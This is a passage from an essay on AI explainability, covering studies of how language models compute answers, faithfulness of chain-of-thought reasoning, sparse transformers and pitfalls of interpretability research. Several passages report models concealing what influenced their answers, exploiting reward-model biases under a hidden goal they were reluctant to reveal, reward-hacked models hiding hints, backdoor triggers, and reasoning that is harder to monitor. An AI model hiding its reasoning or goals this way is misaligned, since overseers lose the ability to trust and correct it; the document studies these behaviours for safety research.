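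Withholding explanations does not stop people from relying too much on a model. In the first two apartment experiments, the model overestimated the price of a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and people who saw no model estimated it more accurately than either group that saw one. Seeing the prediction was apparently enough to raise people's estimates.

A hospital or bank could go further and let the model decide alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found some support for this. In the experiments that also tested the AI by itself, people and AI together did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. If the model is clearly better, human involvement may lower accuracy on average. But without people, the organisation would lose their corrections to the model's errors. With the overpriced apartment, even the people who relied too much on the model came closer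 to the true price than the model did.

None of these comparisons covers rejected borrowers, who cannot learn from a score alone what they could change. A counterfactual explanation would show them, and Xuan's participants misread it less often than the other explanations. But only 53% of participants correctly judged a statement about what it did show, so a lender that uses counterfactuals should first test the wording on borrowers.

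## Whether the objections hold for large language models

Molnar's five objections arose over models that classify cases or score risks. A bank that distrusts its neural network can train a GAM on the same table and often loses little accuracy. But if it wants a program to answer customers' letters, it needs a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models wherever feasible, but they say that language models have no known form that is interpretable by design, so post hoc methods are often the only tools available.

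The objection that performance matters more is stronger for large language models, because no simple model can do some of the tasks they do. Rudin can ask a court to replace COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, with a model made of three rules, but nobody can offer a model that simple for translating a contract. Her demand for interpretable models still applies when an organisation uses a language model for a job that a simpler model could do. For example, a bank that asks a chatbot to score loan applications could have trained a generalised additive model, which is interpretable, on the same information.

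Good test results are also weaker evidence of reliability for a language model than for a loan model, which takes a fixed list of features. A language model accepts any text, so a test can cover only a tiny part of what users will type.

### A model's account of its own arithmetic

When asked for its reasons, a language model usually gives some that sound sensible. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared one such explanation with the computation behind the answer. Their work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a trained network.

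The researchers found that Claude used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimated the total, and the other worked out its last digit, which has to be 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Together they gave the right answer, 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got there, it described the method that schools teach, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It could learn to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, but no text described how to add within its own network.

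The explanation justified the answer, because carrying the 1 does show that the sum is 95, but it was false as an account of what caused the answer. A recruiter who asks a chatbot why it ranked an applicant last could likewise get a plausible reason that played no part in the ranking.

The model's explanation was worse for a harder problem, the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate. It described doing a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one inside the network. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted result.

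The people who defended a photograph they had not chosen did something similar, so these findings lend some support to Hinton's comparison with humans. But the researchers could also test what caused a model's answers, which nobody can do as directly with a judge. They asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". When they replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step.

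Peters's argument that people start to act on the reasons they give does not carry over well to language models either. A model's explanation can influence what it writes later in the same conversation, but the model will still use the same two paths to compute 36 + 59 for the next user who asks.

Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short, simple prompts, and some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. A person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. At three hours each, a thousand answers would take one person working full time about a year and a half. The objection that interpretability slows adoption would therefore hold for any law that required an account of the computation behind each answer.

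### What the reasoning text leaves out

Claude explained its addition after it had answered, but many newer models first write a chain of thought, a passage of intermediate reasoning that leads up to the answer. This text becomes part of the model's input as it continues writing, so the reasoning can help cause the answer, which an explanation written afterwards cannot do.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews the research on whether models' written reasoning is faithful. In 2023 Turpin and co-authors added misleading cues to their questions, such as an answer that an expert had supposedly suggested. The cues changed the models' answers, but the reasoning did not mention them. Lanham and co-authors cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it to see whether the answer would change. The effect varied a great deal from task to task, so on some tasks the reasoning influenced the answer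 much less than a reader would assume.

Chen and co-authors developed the first approach in 2025. The test works as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, though a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), gives 25% as the rate for only some kinds of hint. The unfaithful passages were longer than the faithful ones, so a reader could not treat length as a sign of faithfulness. Chen's team also studied models that had been rewarded in training for exploiting hints, and these models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

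Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate was only 53.9% for hints that invited the model to agree with somebody's suggestion, which users often give without meaning to.

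A user who reads only the final answer learns even less. About 87.5% of the reasoning passages acknowledged the hint, by a count of keywords, compared with 28.6% of the answers that followed. Young thinks the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, including the hint.

The measurements are rough. In earlier work, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall faithfulness rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) mainly argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, but it also warns that a passage can mention a hint that played no part in the reasoning, for instance when it checks the answer at the end.

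Suppose a doctor asks a model whether her patient has pneumonia and mentions that a colleague thinks so. The model's written reasoning lists the fever and the cough and concludes that it is pneumonia. Perhaps the colleague's opinion led the model to look for signs of pneumonia, and those signs led to the answer. The written reasoning would then describe the second step correctly but omit the first. The doctor wanted an independent opinion, and she could not tell from the reasoning that she didn't get one.

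Baker and co-authors defend a more modest use of the model's written reasoning. A supervisor who reads it to catch bad behaviour needs only text that tends to look different when the model misbehaves, not a complete account of the computation. Even this use depends on how developers train their models. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

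### The argument that the valuable abilities cannot be explained

If a model's own words are unreliable, researchers have to examine the network. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that they can never fully succeed. The argument compares language models with expert systems, programs popular in the 1980s for which engineers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as if-then rules:

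1. Suppose people could fully explain a language model.
2. They would then have a set of readable rules that describes its behaviour on every input.
3. A set of readable rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore cannot cover everything the model can do, which contradicts step 2.

Cheng concludes that a model's valuable abilities are exactly the ones that rules cannot capture, because expert systems had already achieved everything that rules can, and it was not enough.

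Cheng argues from an old Chinese story in the *Zhuangzi*, in which Cook Ding carves an ox with perfect skill. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones at that point. That gap depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on how hard he pressed a moment ago. Cheng claims that a manual for this would be impossible to write even in principle, not merely too long, because rules are made of separate steps, while the cook's skill consists of quantities that all affect one another continuously.

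Step 4 cannot support the conclusion. The history of expert systems shows that the rules people wrote after interviewing specialists were weaker than language models, but nobody wrote those rules by studying a trained language model. If researchers ever extracted a complete set of rules from one, that set would be as capable as the model and would be the first counterexample to step 4. The argument rules this out only by assuming its conclusion, that no such set exists.

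The objection about continuous quantities is no stronger. Every planet pulls on every other planet all the time, yet Newton described all these pulls with one short law. A language model also runs on a digital computer, which carries out separate instructions one after another. These instructions and the weights are a complete set of rules for the model's behaviour. People can't read these rules because they include billions of numbers, so the obstacle appears to be size, although Cheng denies this.

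Even a sound version of the argument would show only that no readable set of rules covers everything a model does, which is less than Cheng concludes. A readable set of rules might still explain how the model translates French, for example, and fail only to explain how it plays chess.

Cheng adds that using a larger AI system to explain a smaller one would not solve the problem, because somebody would then have to explain the larger system. But people can check an explanation without understanding the system that produced it. A teacher can mark a proof without knowing how the pupil thought of it, and a researcher can test a claim about part of a network by changing that part and running the network again.

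A "Complexity Gap Theorem", which Cheng cites from earlier work, has a firmer basis. It belongs to algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex a function is by the length of the shortest program that computes it. In Cheng's summary, any explanation significantly simpler than the model must fail on some inputs. The basic idea takes one line. Let f be the model, g an explanation precise enough to run as a program, and K(f) the length of the shortest program that computes f:

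if g(x) = f(x) for every input x, then length of g ≥ K(f)

An explanation that always agrees with the model is itself a program that computes the model's outputs, so any explanation shorter than the shortest such program must disagree with the model on some input. Rudin made much the same point when she said that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model.

But this reasoning does not show how often a short explanation fails, or whether its failures matter. An explanation counts as a failure whether it is wrong about one input in a billion or half of them. K(f) also does not depend on the size of the network. A network with a billion weights that had learned only to add two numbers would have a very short explanation. The theorem limits how simply we can describe everything a model does, but it does not rule out a simple explanation of how the model does one particular thing.

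Cheng accepts most of this and objects only to the goal of explaining everything. Cheng considers interpretability research valuable when it narrows the most dangerous blind spots and builds local causal understanding.

### Language models with most of their connections removed

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to find out how much ability a language model loses when it is made easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to continue Python programs. After each training step they set all but the largest weights in every part of the network to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections, so the network could not easily spread one concept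 over many neurons.

Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close a quotation with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of connected parts, called a circuit, that could still do the task well when every other part was frozen at its average value. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, performance on the task dropped severely.

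The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. At the end of the quoted text, a later component uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it, which determines which mark the model writes. A reader can follow the whole process, as with a small decision tree.

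A conventional program could do most of the 20 tasks, such as closing quotation marks, so the circuits do not refute Cheng's view that the more valuable abilities are different. Gao and colleagues themselves think more capable models might do complex things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will probably never match the most capable models.

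Sparse models may eventually need less compute, since "Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" describes considerable room for better training methods and software. It also reports that enlarging a model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved its text prediction and made its circuits smaller. The researchers have not managed to extend these gains beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

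Sparse models may also help people understand ordinary ones. In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with translators that convert its internal activity into that of an ordinary model and back. When they switched the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type from double to single and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark. If this works for larger models, a company could keep using an efficient ordinary model and examine selected behaviour, such as deception, through a sparse one.

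The objection about linear models also applies here. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike those in ordinary models. But someone with a sentence explaining each of ten million weights would be no better off than Lipton's reader with ten thousand coefficients, because she could not put them all together. The circuits are readable because they are small. Even so, Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of the three they interpreted by hand, which they had picked because they looked simple.

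### Structure in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. If one test in twenty gives a false alarm, a thousand tests will give about fifty.

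*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. Its example uses BERT, an early language model, with random weights, so the network has learned nothing. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for internal activity that matched whether a review was favourable. They found apparently significant matches. A probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity, could also tell favourable from unfavourable reviews better than chance.

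A standard correction for the number of tests removes the first result. The probe is a harder problem because even a random network responds differently to different words. A probe can therefore learn that the activity produced by "awful" goes with bad reviews, even though the network has learned nothing about film reviews.

The remedy is to run the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights and compare the results. Suppose a probe is right 80% of the time on a trained network, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. If the same kind of probe is right 70% of the time on the random copy, only 10 of the 30 percentage points above guessing can be due to what the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports experiments in which this comparison eliminated some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. Adebayo's team had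 used the same idea to test saliency maps in 2018.

The problem also affects a newer tool, the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of many possible features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person would recognise, such as a city or a programming error.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which sparse autoencoders found features that look meaningful even in transformers with random weights. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that simple linear probes detected harmful requests better than detectors built from an autoencoder's features, and it made research on autoencoders a lower priority. Linear probes are also much cheaper to build, so a company that only wants to catch harmful requests has little reason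 to use anything more complex.

Comparing a network with a random copy cannot expose every false explanation. A trained network often has several paths that could each produce the same behaviour. A researcher who blocks one path and sees no change may wrongly conclude that the network never used it, and one who finds a sufficient path may overlook the others. Exhaustive studies of very small networks have found many incompatible explanations that all fit the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends asking more specific questions through targeted interventions, and judging an explanation by whether it helps people predict and control the network.

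Goodfellow's worry about users having an illusion of understanding also extends to researchers. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, when they built an AI agent to save human labour. The agent runs experiments on the parts of a circuit and describes what each part does. On six circuits that human experts had already explained, its descriptions agreed fairly well with the published ones.

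The agreement between the agent's explanations and the experts' was poor evidence. The language model inside the agent showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published explanations, and it could guess others from superficial clues. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments of its own did about as well. Some of the experts' explanations were also doubtful. Researchers had labelled one component as attending to the previous word or word fragment, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to that word or fragment in only 42% of cases.

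### What looking inside has found

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, made the best-known case for the field in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He thinks it is unacceptable for people not to understand how very powerful systems work, and he wants interpretability to mature before such systems arrive. Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most problems in a model reliably by 2027.

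*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) gives a reason why testing a model's behaviour may not be enough. A developer checking a model for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave, could run a million tests without typing the trigger. Testing similarly could not reveal the asthma problem in the pneumonia records.

Researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit known biases in the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model was reluctant to reveal this goal when asked, but the researchers found internal features that represented the biases. This is encouraging, because it suggests that inspecting a model's internals could reveal things that questioning it does not. However, the researchers had planted the goal and knew what to look for, and it would be much harder to find a goal that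 nobody suspects.

In one of their sparse models, Gao and colleagues found a fault that nobody had planted. The model had to close a Python list with one bracket, or with two if the list was inside another list. They found that its circuit estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so the estimate falls as the text gets longer. If two brackets each contribute 1 and everything else contributes 0, the average is 0.2 over 10 pieces of text but only 0.02 over 100. They therefore predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way.

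A tester might have found this fault by trying longer lists, but only if she had thought to try them. The circuit showed which inputs to try. Caruana's team gained the same advantage by reading the curves of their pneumonia model. So far, though, most of the faults researchers have found this way in language models are minor ones in small models.

Orgad and colleagues admit that interpretability research as a whole has had little practical effect. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough. In one benchmark, a well-written prompt or some extra training often worked better for changing a model's behaviour than methods based on its internals. Most of these methods also need access to the weights, which the companies with the most powerful models usually keep secret.

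Some researchers propose judging interpretability research by whether it leads someone to make a better decision than they would have without it, and want its methods compared with the ordinary alternatives. They describe a few successes. In one, researchers worked out which training examples were harming a robot's performance, and achieved the best results to date with only 33% of the original data. This standard is a fair reply to people who put performance first, because it judges interpretability by its results. By that standard, sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests.

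Companies replace their models every few months, so the value of a finding also depends on whether it holds for the next model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tested this with a very simple component, one that attends to the piece of text just before the current one. He examined models of four sizes, each trained nine times from different random starting weights. The component appeared at nearly the same stage of training in all of them, after roughly 2 billion pieces of text, but its position in the network varied. The largest model had 410 million weights, far fewer than a commercial one. If the pattern holds for larger models and more complicated components, researchers will know what to look for in a new model but will have to locate the component again.
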